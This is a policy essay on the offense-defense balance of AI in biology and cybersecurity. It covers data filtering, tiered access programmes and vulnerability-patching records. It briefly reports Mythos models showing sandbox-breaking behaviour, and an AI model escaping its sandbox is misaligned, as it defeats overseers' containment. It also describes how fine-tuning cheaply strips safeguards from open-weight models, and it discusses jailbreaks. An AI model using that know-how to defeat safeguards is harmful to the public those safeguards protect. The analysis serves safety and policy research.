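Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating a threat and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in a coding environment. These models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. In both domains, o3 was itself below "High", the level at which OpenAI's safety framework requires stronger safeguards.

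OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests on the larger model and concluded that it did not reach High capability in either domain. For biology alone, OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well or better. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models.

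If the only test were a comparison with existing open models, a long series of releases could pass because each adds only a little to what is already available. The fixed limit at High prevents this.

OpenAI assessed gpt-oss separately in cybersecurity and biology but could make only one decision about releasing its weights. If the model had passed in cybersecurity and failed in biology, the company could not have released only its cybersecurity capabilities. The release of an open model therefore depends on the domain that calls for the most caution. This did not affect gpt-oss, which was not capable enough to fail in either domain. But OpenAI already treated a hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology and chemistry in 2025, and leading models have improved greatly since. An open model as capable as Mythos 5 would probably fail the same test, so its developer would need a safeguard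 that still works after release.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

The most promising safeguard of this kind is to keep a model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards. They trained one on an ordinary collection of text, and for others they first removed documents containing terms linked to dangerous biology, about 8 percent of the total in the first and main stage of training. In one version, they used a classifier to check some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

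The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary model on questions about weapons-related biology, and about as well on unrelated subjects. When the researchers fine-tuned them on the missing material, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

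A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it in a prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts how the model processes harmful text, reduced this problem. But no combination of safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. They point out that a person who can find the information can also read it without the model's help.

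This gap could be useful on a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without the dangerous knowledge, then connect it to a database of that knowledge for trusted users only. Filtering alone takes the knowledge away from both vaccine researchers and attackers.

It is less clear how long the ignorance lasts in an open model. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run several thousand. They think getting good training data would be a greater obstacle, since a harmless set of stand-in documents and test questions in biology and other fields cost more than $200,000 to make. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing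 for an attacker who already has suitable data and the skill to use it.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested filtering on specialised biological models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters by removing viral proteins from the training data. This made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins, but barely changed their performance on other proteins. On one important test, most of the loss came from a single family of viruses. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance and cost no more than about $80 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, but from a very low starting point.

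Researchers also dispute why filtered models resist fine-tuning. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that the resistance measured in *Deep Ignorance* may not come from the missing data, and that removing information cannot by itself guarantee that a model will be slow to recover it. If they are right, a developer can't infer from filtered training data that a model will be safe to publish, and has to test it against determined attempts to change it.

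Newer methods may be harder to undo. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered the training data and also trained the model to perform badly on the unwanted subject, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. In a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker would need more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to recover the knowledge as after filtering alone. Even so, an attack that cost $100 would cost only $2,000 if the cost rose 20 times. This is a rough estimate, because the experiments used different models and subjects.

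Maiwald and colleagues also describe a method that trains a model to store the knowledge of one domain in a small subset of its parameters, which the developer can then remove. A single training run would produce a complete model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. This comes close to what the allocation rule requires, but the reduced model would still have to withstand fine-tuning meant to restore the removed knowledge.

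None of this research shows that a developer could remove hacking skills in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Much of the skill of finding software flaws is probably ordinary programming skill, so removing it would make the model much less useful to people who write and repair software. The difficulty of removing hacking skills matters less if the aim is to spread cybersecurity tools while restricting biology capabilities, though it is a greater concern for systems that rarely get patches, such as old controllers in a water plant.

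### Keeping the weights back

For the most capable models, the remaining option is to withhold the weights. This keeps the classifiers and separate versions working, but it also restricts users who have no interest in biology. For example, a hospital could not use the model to search its own software for vulnerabilities without sending private data to a company, because the model contains too much information about biological viruses.

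Withholding capabilities also restricts only the developer's own model. Anyone who stole the weights would get every capability without the safeguards, and another developer may publish a comparable model. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open models usually lag closed ones by six to twelve months, which is somewhat longer than AISI's more recent figure for cyber tasks.

A developer can give a network defender and a biologist different capabilities on a hosted model if it accepts some false refusals and occasional jailbreaks. Open release removes the classifiers and the distinction between versions. A model that was never trained on a domain still lacks that knowledge when it is released, but people with the right data have added it for less than the price of a textbook. If a developer considers a general model's biology capabilities too dangerous to release openly, it currently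 has no proven way to release the model for cybersecurity alone.

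## Who is trusted with access

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can give some users more access than others, but then it has to decide whom to trust. AI companies now run programmes that give trusted users more access, an approach that falls between publishing a model and keeping it secret.

These programmes follow a policy idea called differential access, which means giving defenders earlier or fuller use of a capability than potential attackers get. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) trace the term to their May 2025 report. They meant it to cover anything that widens the gap between defenders and attackers, including help for defenders who would not otherwise adopt the tools.

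### Three approaches

The 2025 report sets out three approaches to AI with cybersecurity skills:

- Promote access. The developer opens the capability to everyone, perhaps by publishing the weights, and encourages defenders to use it. This suits lower-risk capabilities.
- Manage access. The developer checks users and sorts them into tiers, and the more trusted tiers get more. This suits capabilities of medium risk and some of higher risk.
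- Deny by default. Only a few selected defenders get the capability, under strict security and constant monitoring. This suits the highest risks, such as a model that would give a criminal gang the abilities of a state.

Even the third approach is meant to help defenders. If a model is too dangerous to share, its owner could use it to stage attacks on other organisations' systems with their permission, then tell them which weaknesses it found. Without an arrangement like this, defenders would be unprepared if an attacker stole the model or built a similar one.

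To choose an approach, the developer first rates the model's skill in several areas of cybersecurity, from 0 (none) to 6 (equal to a well-resourced state), and uses the highest score. The developer then sets a specific goal and looks for defenders who could help reach it. It judges them by their maturity, meaning how secure they are and how well they can adopt new tools, and by their criticality, meaning how much depends on them. A maker of operating systems usually scores high on both. A water utility may be critical but immature, so it needs help as well as access.

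Suppose a model can find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them, and testers rate it 5, equal to a moderately resourced state. That is a strong reason not to give everyone the full capability. The developer wants to remove flaws from widely used open-source libraries. The libraries' maintainers and independent security researchers could help with this far more than a water utility, which could do little. The developer therefore chooses managed access. The public version refuses to write exploits, but researchers who have proved their identity can ask for them if they accept closer logging of their work. If the model could find and exploit flaws so fast that the usual process of reporting and repair broke down, the developer would move to deny by default.

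This procedure replaces the first step of the allocation rule. The report acknowledges that a full assessment would consider the offense-defense balance, but it describes this as difficult and recommends using the model's skill, which is easier to test, as a stand-in for risk. However, a more skilled model is usually more useful to defenders too, so the skill score indicates how much is at stake without showing whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

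### Anthropic: from a closed group to three tiers

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, began with a policy close to deny by default. Anthropic said it gave Claude Mythos Preview to launch partners and more than 40 other organisations responsible for critical software, and it promised $100 million in usage credits. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, so it aimed to let the makers of the most important software repair that software first.

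SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reported in June that the group's new members included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. It also cited a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access.

In August, Anthropic began to offer defenders results from Claude Mythos 5 without access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when a user can steer the model directly. The company's Claude Security product lets customers use the model only for tasks that its designers chose. Customers can scan code and get a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they cannot use the scan to ask Mythos for an exploit. This resembles the 2025 report's idea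 of offering a dangerous model as a service, except that Anthropic sells Claude Security to any business on its Enterprise plan.

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had relaxed the safeguards on weaker models for approved security teams. The merged programme has three tiers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*.

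| Tier | Who can join | Checks | Work allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams protecting their own systems, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Proof of identity; Anthropic aims to reply within days | Investigating incidents, analyzing malware, confirming flaws |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only, such as security testing firms | Proof of the business, logins that resist phishing, controlled credentials; may take weeks | The same, plus attacks on systems they have permission to test |
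| Specialized Access | A small group authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight software | Review by Anthropic together with the US government | Nearly everything |

All three tiers include Mythos models, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, so they differ mainly in what the safeguards block. Anthropic measured the difference by running Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten challenges that require a multistage cyber operation. For a user outside the programme, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they stopped 46 at some point, and four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they stopped none, and the model completed 34.

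Defense Access therefore keeps most of the restrictions on attacks. This makes it safer to admit many members after a quick check, but a member who needs to test a defense by attacking it must qualify for the next tier. Even in that tier, real-time blocks prevent actions such as deploying ransomware.

Anthropic's data retention applies to members too, although the company has temporarily exempted organisations it had already approved to use its newest models without retention. It also plans to let eligible companies store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. Defenders have good reason to want this, because a record of their requests could reveal weak points in their networks.

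The US government helps review applicants to the top tier, so access to that tier is partly a political decision. A power company outside the United States that wants to test its grid with the fewest restrictions must now pass this joint review. Anthropic has said it wants to admit organisations both in the United States and overseas, and the lower two tiers do not appear to require the same review.

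### OpenAI: tiers in cybersecurity and biology

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which has several tiers, began with managed access. OpenAI vets researchers and organisations, and gave those it approved a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards on finding bugs, studying malware and reverse engineering attacks, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

In June, Ee and Kraprayoon contrasted Anthropic's practice of giving access to a small group with OpenAI's case for wider distribution under graduated safeguards. The two approaches are now more alike, because Anthropic also has access tiers. Newer OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, also have safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks.

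In biology, OpenAI has moved towards wider access for defenders. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announces two kinds of access to GPT-Rosalind, the company's life sciences model. The Rosalind Biodefense programme pays for trusted developers to use the model and helps them launch defensive tools. Universities, nonprofits, companies and other qualified teams anywhere in the world can apply if their work has a clear public benefit. OpenAI has separately opened the model to selected US and allied government agencies with approved missions in public health or biodefense.

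The first participants work on several of the defenses that matter most when response time is short. Fourth Eon Biosecurity is testing the model in software that screens DNA orders by what each sequence would do, which might catch designs that resemble no known threat. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying whether AI can help scientists choose better candidates for medical countermeasures. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, wants to be able to produce a vaccine against a new threat within 100 days. These are plans and early trials, so it is not yet clear how much the model helps.

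Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is a similar step. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported in November that organisations could also apply for Mythos 5.2 through the program.

### Danger as well as domain

In practice, companies consider more than the domain when they apply the allocation rule. They restrict their strongest cyber models, although many people consider cybersecurity easier to defend than biology, and they are giving selected defenders more access to biological AI.

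The danger of each capability explains who gets access better than its domain does. Anyone can use Anthropic's generally available models to review code, patch known problems and look for flaws in source code they own. Penetration testing is open only to approved organisations, and only a small group can test power grids with few restrictions. A single rule for cybersecurity would treat all these uses alike.

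Public access still depends on the domain. Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, still blocks most biology research tasks, but in cybersecurity it blocks mainly high-risk work. Anthropic reports that in early testing this version blocked about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity requests and about 40 percent fewer biology requests than its predecessor, with equally robust safeguards. Better classifiers may therefore widen access in both domains even if the offense-defense balance stays the same.

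Commercial interest may also explain part of the pattern. Axios points out that selective access lets companies earn money from their most powerful models while keeping them from the general public. The companies' choices therefore show that restricting access to models according to how dangerous they are is workable, but they are weak evidence that it is the best policy.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

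The programmes have found many flaws. Anthropic reported in May that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. By October, partners had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, and Anthropic had found about 5,500 more in open-source software.

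Punto Informatico reports that the partners' figure comes from a survey of only 33 organisations and that Anthropic believes the real effect is at least five times larger. It also reports that more than 9,300 patches have been released, equal to about 7 percent of the reported flaws. That percentage is only a rough guide to the share of flaws fixed, since one patch can repair several flaws and a company can correct its own systems without releasing a patch.

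The records for open-source software are more detailed. By late May, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75 (14 percent). Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) counted 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes in early June. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger when the project was almost five months old. Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings by then, but only 2,736 were in the ledger, with 202 marked as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but readers can check his counts against the ledger.

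Most of the delay comes after discovery, when people have to confirm that a flaw is real, report it, and write and test a patch. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. It also pointed out that the usual 90 days for repair had not yet passed and that some maintainers patch without a public notice. The 90-day explanation had become weaker by the time Garrity looked.

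In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Mythos was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which is some independent evidence of its strength. But the ranges test whole attacks on networks, so they do not show which model finds the most flaws in code.

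The severity ratings are also open to some doubt. Outside security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of the open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. About 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. Garrity found a larger gap among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5 percent of them in the top two severity categories, compared with 51.3 percent for the maintainers. Overrated flaws can waste maintainers' time and delay more urgent repairs.

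Organisations that own their code can patch flaws much faster than open-source projects. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes much of the speed to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The comparison does not account for how serious or difficult the flaws were, but it suggests that giving a good model to the people who can make the repairs may get more flaws fixed than giving a better model to others.

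Mozilla is one such organisation, and it still benefits from stronger models. Its engineer Brian Grinstead told Help Net Security that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs in the browser. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1. Early access works best for this kind of defender, though the continuing discoveries also mean that earlier searches missed a lot.

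### Access without the capacity to use it

The repair figures support the main argument in *Beyond Glasswing*. Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which helps only if people use the time it buys to prepare. China controlled Covid-19 within its borders for about two years, but too few elderly people got vaccinated, its vaccines were less potent than Western ones, and a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. Defenders have little time to prepare because open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones.

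They want governments to organise three kinds of work:

- Choosing whom to help first. Security and cloud companies can protect many customers at once, while attacks on energy or water systems would do the most immediate harm.
- Turning models into tools that fit a particular workplace. A US health research agency, ARPA-H, is spending more than $40 million on automated tools that find and patch flaws in hospitals, and one team is building digital copies of hospital systems for testing.
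- Sending engineers to organisations that cannot install or supervise the tools themselves.

Anthropic's later changes address some of this criticism. Security companies are building Mythos into products that hospitals and utilities already use, so these organisations may benefit without learning to operate a new model. A new fund will give $35 million in credits to groups that help secure open-source software, including by patching it. But credits pay for computing, and in May there were too few people to check and repair flaws. AI can do some of that work, although someone still has to make sure that a patch does not break a hospital's system.

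An early-access programme can therefore succeed at its stated task and still leave most organisations exposed. Flaws waiting in a queue are particularly risky because other people are finding some of the same ones. Garrity found 18 that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

### Companies as gatekeepers

Before these programmes, security companies competed mostly through their staff, data and equipment. Axios argues that they now also need access to the best models, which gives Anthropic and OpenAI power over their customers' industry. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. If approved companies can find flaws or build products that others cannot, a competitor that is refused access could lose its business, even if it is just as trustworthy.

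AI companies may have a conflict of interest in deciding who gets access, because they also sell security products. The 2025 report suggests letting an independent body accredit experts, partly because a developer might otherwise have to judge a competitor. Publishing the conditions for each tier also helps, because applicants can see what they have to prove. A government can review the decisions too, but it may favor national interests over the security of software used worldwide. As long as access is limited, somebody has to decide who gets it, and none of these arrangements removes the power that comes with that decision.

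Small teams are at a disadvantage. Individual researchers cannot join Anthropic's Red Team tier, however experienced they are, and can enter the Defense tier only if they have a record of reporting flaws. A newcomer has to build that record with weaker tools. Organisations with a security department can more easily meet requirements for controlled credentials. These conditions guard against stolen accounts and dishonest applicants, which could do a lot of damage, but they also exclude some of the defenders with the fewest alternatives. *Who Pays?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the heaviest losses from AI-powered attacks may fall on small and foreign firms.

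Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality*, examine what happens when good defense is too expensive for many organisations. In their basic model, a defense costs c and stops an attack with probability p. A successful attack costs the defender w, and stopping it brings the defender a benefit b. When attacks are common, defending pays only if

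p · (b + w) > c

In one example, p is 0.09, b is 0.37 and w is 0.43, so the left side is 0.07. The defense costs 0.34, so organisations give it up and the attacks continue. In another, p is 0.54 and both b and w are 0.47, so the left side is 0.51. The defense costs 0.41, so defending is worthwhile. It also stops enough attacks to make attacking unprofitable, because each attempt costs the attacker 0.18 and gains 0.11 on average (0.24 if it succeeds).

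Bashir and colleagues then let defenders choose between strong, expensive protection and weak, cheap protection. Defenders tend to copy others that are doing better, and the high cost of strong protection pushes most towards the weak kind. When a small group always chooses strong protection, some others follow, but not enough to keep the population secure, because the group still bears the high cost. If a subsidy removes that cost disadvantage, strong protection spreads much further and fewer attacks succeed.

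This result supports paying for selected defenders' tools, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with credits and sponsored access. But the numbers are illustrative, and the benefit to everyone else depends on whether other organisations can copy the selected ones. A small hospital may see that strong protection works and still have no one to install it, or may not qualify for access to the model that makes it possible.

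## How reliably a domain can be classified

Access programmes rate a model's skill partly because skill is easier to measure than the offense-defense balance. But the allocation rule depends on the balance. People can misjudge the balance if they choose a category so broad that it contains tools with opposite effects, have only weak measurements, or are biased towards one answer.

### Different tools in the same domain

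In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue that most AI technology is neutral in itself, and that the same system can be offense-dominant in one application and defense-dominant in another. For example, a model that predicts protein structures can help scientists find treatments or help someone design a harmful agent. They therefore list features that affect how people use a system, such as how easily users can modify it and how its developer releases it, rather than trying to classify applications.

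The same problem arises within a single domain. The table compares three kinds of biological tool. Its conclusions are inferred from how the tools work, and nobody appears to have checked them with measurements.

| Tool | Use to a defender | Use to an attacker | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air filtration | Reduces the spread of any airborne disease | Almost none | Favors defense |
| Software that screens DNA orders | Stops some dangerous orders before anyone fills them | A private copy shows which sequences would pass | Favors defense if DNA companies control it, less clear if anyone can download it |
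| Protein design models | Help to design vaccines and treatments | Help to design new versions of toxins | Depends on the user and on how quickly a treatment could follow |

Screening software is harder to classify than an air filter because an attacker with a copy could keep changing a DNA sequence until the software accepted it. But giving the software to everyone would also help small DNA companies that do not screen their orders. The classification may depend on how many of these companies would start screening.

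Design models are even harder to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes an early demonstration in which researchers used trivial changes to make a tool meant to reduce the toxicity of molecules increase it instead. A tool's intended purpose is therefore a poor guide to whether it favors offense or defense. AI-generated designs also often fail and need laboratory testing, which favors users with good laboratories, most of whom are defenders.

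A defender with a better design model may still be at a disadvantage. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The attacker needs one harmful substance, while the defender needs a treatment that works, is safe and arrives in time.

Developers restrict access to biological AI tools to different degrees. Google DeepMind lets only selected researchers use its protein design model AlphaProteo, while anyone can download ConoDL, which designs toxins. *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a survey that found safeguards in only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools.

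Sorting by tool does not always help, because some tools do the same thing for attackers and defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which sets out the three approaches to differential access, gives the example of an AI system that tests a network by attacking it. To classify such a system, an analyst has to know who will use it and on which networks.

Military technology is also hard to classify. Kallenborn points out in *Swords and Shields* that militaries can make almost any weapon autonomous. Cheap drones may overwhelm air defenses, but autonomy can also improve those defenses. Kallenborn also thinks unreliable machines may favor defenders, who can more easily shape the battlefield to confuse them. In Syria, for example, Russia's Uran-9 unmanned combat vehicle struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away. If unreliability does favor defenders, a weapon's classification could change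 when its manufacturer fixes its faults.

### Two balances between two countries

Even for one kind of weapon, two rivals have two offense-defense balances, one for each possible attacker. One critic of current thinking about AI and biology illustrates this with two invented countries, Countryland on open plains and Nationplace in the mountains.

To seize half of Nationplace, Countryland would have to spend three times as much as Nationplace would need to stop it. The ratio of attack costs to defense costs is 3:1, which favors defense. If Nationplace attacked instead, it would spend only a sixth of what Countryland would need for its defense. That ratio is 1:6, which favors offense. The compound balance is the product of the two:

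(3 / 1) · (1 / 6) = 1 / 2

A result below 1 means that the pair as a whole leans towards attack. For every dollar that Nationplace spends, Countryland needs three dollars to attack or six to defend, so attacking is cheaper for Countryland. Nationplace has the advantage in both roles, but its advantage is twice as large when it attacks. Both countries may therefore prefer to attack, although one of the two balances favors defense.

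The compound balance shows only which role suits each country better. In the example, Countryland would still have to outspend its enemy three to one, and seizing half of Nationplace might not make the plains safer. The ratios also depend on the objective. Countryland's ratio falls from 3:1 to 1:1 if it tries to take all of Nationplace, because the small population there cannot defend the whole territory.

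The critic then adds a third country, Stateground, which has contagious biological weapons but fears that the disease would spread back to its own people. When Countryland builds walls along its borders, its defense against Nationplace improves from 1:6 to 1:1, and the compound balance between them rises to 3:1. But the walls would also keep an epidemic inside Countryland, so Stateground has less reason to hold back, and the balance between Countryland and Stateground becomes 1:50.

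The critic combines the two results with a geometric mean, √(3 × 0.02), which is about 0.24, or roughly 1:4. By this measure, the region with its walls favors attack. An ordinary average of the two is 1.51, which favors defense. The critic admits that nobody has settled how to combine balances. Calling a whole domain defense-dominant therefore requires measuring the balance in each conflict and choosing a rule for combining the results.

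The compound balance doesn't apply well to a lone attacker. It assumes that each side can choose between attacking the other and protecting itself, but a person who wants to release a virus has no territory to invade. The closest thing to attacking that person first is an arrest, which depends mostly on whether the police can find them. A well-resourced terrorist group with a base is more like a rival state.

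The point about objectives does apply to lone attackers. Someone who wants to poison the people in one building faces different defenses from someone who wants to start a pandemic. The allocation rule is mainly meant to keep AI from criminals and terrorists, so the compound balance is a limited objection to it. The objection matters more for restrictions aimed at rival states.

### Whether anyone can measure the balance

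Scholars of war have argued for decades about how to measure the offense-defense balance. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, notes in an article on cyber offense that the literature became confused about how to do this and even about its central variables.

Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann argued in detail in 1998 that the offense-defense balance can be measured. Like Lynn-Jones, they defined the balance as a ratio of attack costs to defense costs, in their case for taking territory. The ratio depends on technology, but also on geography, nationalism, the size of the forces and how easily a conqueror can use what it captures. Glaser and Kaufmann assumed that both states would choose their best available strategies, and they treated differences in military skill separately. Analysts could then estimate the ratio with methods military planners already use to compare forces.

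Keir Lieber objected to such broad definitions. If the balance includes nearly everything that affects a war, it becomes a forecast of who will win and no longer explains why. He tested a narrower version, in which technology that improves mobility favors attack and technology that improves firepower favors defense. He found that it explained the outcomes of wars poorly. Railways, for example, should have helped defenders, because an invader cannot easily use the enemy's tracks. Yet Prussia used its own railways in quick victories over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870.

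Glaser and Kaufmann have a partial answer, because their ratio compares costs and leaves out how much each state can afford. A rich state can win despite an unfavorable balance. But analysts must still choose between a balance based on technology alone, which is easier to measure but may predict little, and a broader one, which may predict more but requires a separate study of each conflict.

Two reasonable tests can also give opposite answers. Huntley and Shives report in *The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace* that Andrew Krepinevich considers cyber conflict offense-dominant because an attacker with the same resources as the defender will win. Martin Libicki instead asked, as Jervis did, how much extra defense it takes to offset another dollar of attack.

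The two tests can disagree, as in the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws. If each side puts in one unit of effort, the attacker has 23 flaws to use, so Krepinevich's test favors attack. But if the attacker then adds a little more effort, the defender can bring the number back to 23 with 58 percent as much extra effort, so Libicki's test favors defense. If each side puts in a tenth of a unit, the defender needs about 9.5 times as much extra effort as the attacker, and both tests favor attack. Libicki concluded from American spending around 2009 that attack had the advantage, but noted that the figures came from a period with little conflict.

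Data on real attacks are hard to interpret too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a rise in cyberattacks may come from AI, other causes, or better detection. In biology, laws and treaties limit the experiments researchers can run and publish, so they often study harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones. Governments also keep much of the relevant information secret.

### Why skill can matter more than technology

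Stephen Biddle criticised the theory for paying too little attention to how armies fight. In March 1918, the German army broke through British trenches after years in which most attacks on the Western Front had failed. It had very few tanks and no decisive new weapon, and relied mainly on accurate artillery fire and on small groups of infantry that slipped between the strongest positions. An analyst who looked only at the weapons would have expected another failure.

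In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Rebecca Slayton similarly argues that attackers in cyberspace have succeeded mostly because they had simpler goals and because defenders managed their systems poorly. An organisation can check software for common errors before using it, keep scanning for flaws and install updates promptly. Skilled people account for most of the cost on both sides, so two organisations with the same software can face very different balances. An ISSF roundtable of security scholars summarised her as arguing that some kinds of offense have an advantage against some kinds of defense.

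Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage machines at Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The attackers had to know how the plant's engineers controlled the pressure in the machines. This knowledge is not usually stored on computers, so they needed human spies to gather it. Slayton estimates that the operation probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months.

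This could be correct even if Hendrycks and his co-authors are right that attackers have the advantage in critical infrastructure, because the two judgements concern different attacks. Secretly damaging particular machines requires detailed knowledge of how they work, but an attacker who only wants to shut down a water plant may need much less.

Cost alone also does not determine whether an attack is worthwhile. In the journal article behind her brief, *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Slayton argues that any measurement must include the value of the operation to each side. Suppose an attack costs $100 million, the defense costs $10 million, and the attack has an even chance of success. The costs strongly favor defense, but an attacker who values success at $1 billion can still expect to gain $400 million. Slayton thinks both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme far more than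 they spent on Stuxnet, so she warns against complacency about industrial systems.

Glaser and Kaufmann assume that both sides use their best strategies, which makes the balance easier to measure but less useful for deciding who should have access to AI. Murphy and Stone point out that many defenders do not use their best strategies, so the estimate would not describe the hospitals that need the most help.

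AI also makes it harder to separate technology from skill, because a model can provide some of the skill. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) applies Slayton's argument to advanced AI and notes that the costs of building and managing a capable organisation are higher for some actors than for others. A test of the model alone would miss this difference.

### Who judges, and what they want to believe

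Some mistakes about the balance come from the people who judge it, and the best-known case is Europe before the First World War. In 1984, Stephen Van Evera and Jack Snyder argued that a "cult of the offensive" had spread among European leaders and generals. These leaders and generals believed that attack would bring quick victory, even though machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defense stronger. According to Van Evera, this belief encouraged states to mobilise early, because they feared that waiting might lose them the war in its first weeks.

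Snyder explained the belief partly by the interests of armies. An offensive plan let generals decide how a war would begin, gave them reasons to ask for larger forces, and brought them prestige and more independence from civilian leaders. The generals need not have been dishonest, since people can sincerely prefer the theory that makes their own work most important.

Historians have questioned how widely people held this belief. Michael Howard found that officers had studied the firepower of recent wars and expected terrible losses, but thought that soldiers with high morale could still attack successfully. Stig Förster argued that senior German planners feared a long war. Lieber used this newer research to argue that German leaders accepted a risk they understood, and Snyder disputed his interpretation. The case is therefore uncertain evidence that a mistake about the balance caused the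 war. It better supports the narrower claim that organisations may favor plans that suit them.

Smythe argues in *Cult of the Cyber Offensive* that American military leaders and policymakers have a similar misperception about cyberspace. Slayton notes that many people cite the supposed advantage of offense to argue for spending more on offensive operations. She also thinks the belief is understandable, because breaches are so common and there is often nothing to report when a defense works.

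In AI policy, a company that sells access to a restricted model benefits if people think the model is too dangerous to publish, while one that publishes its weights benefits if they think defense has the advantage. The critic who invented Countryland sees a "cult of the defensive" among people who expect new technology to make attacks hopeless. The companies' interests are a reason to ask for evidence that an outsider can check, though they do not show that anyone is wrong.

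The research may also be unbalanced. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) examined 16 surveys of research on AI security and found that 11 cited more papers on attack than on defense. The most extreme ratio was 34 to 1, though much of that imbalance is explained by the survey's topic, which was one class of attack. These counts show what researchers write about and don't measure the resources that attack and defense require, but a policymaker who relied on this literature could easily get the impression that attackers have the advantage.

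### Defenses that rivals see as threats

People can also disagree about a technology because it protects one country and endangers another. Missile defense is the standard example. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 nuclear missiles, and one of them builds interceptors that can destroy 40. The interceptors would make little difference if the other country fired everything it had. But if the country with interceptors attacked first and destroyed all but 50 of the other's missiles, the interceptors could stop 40 of those 50.

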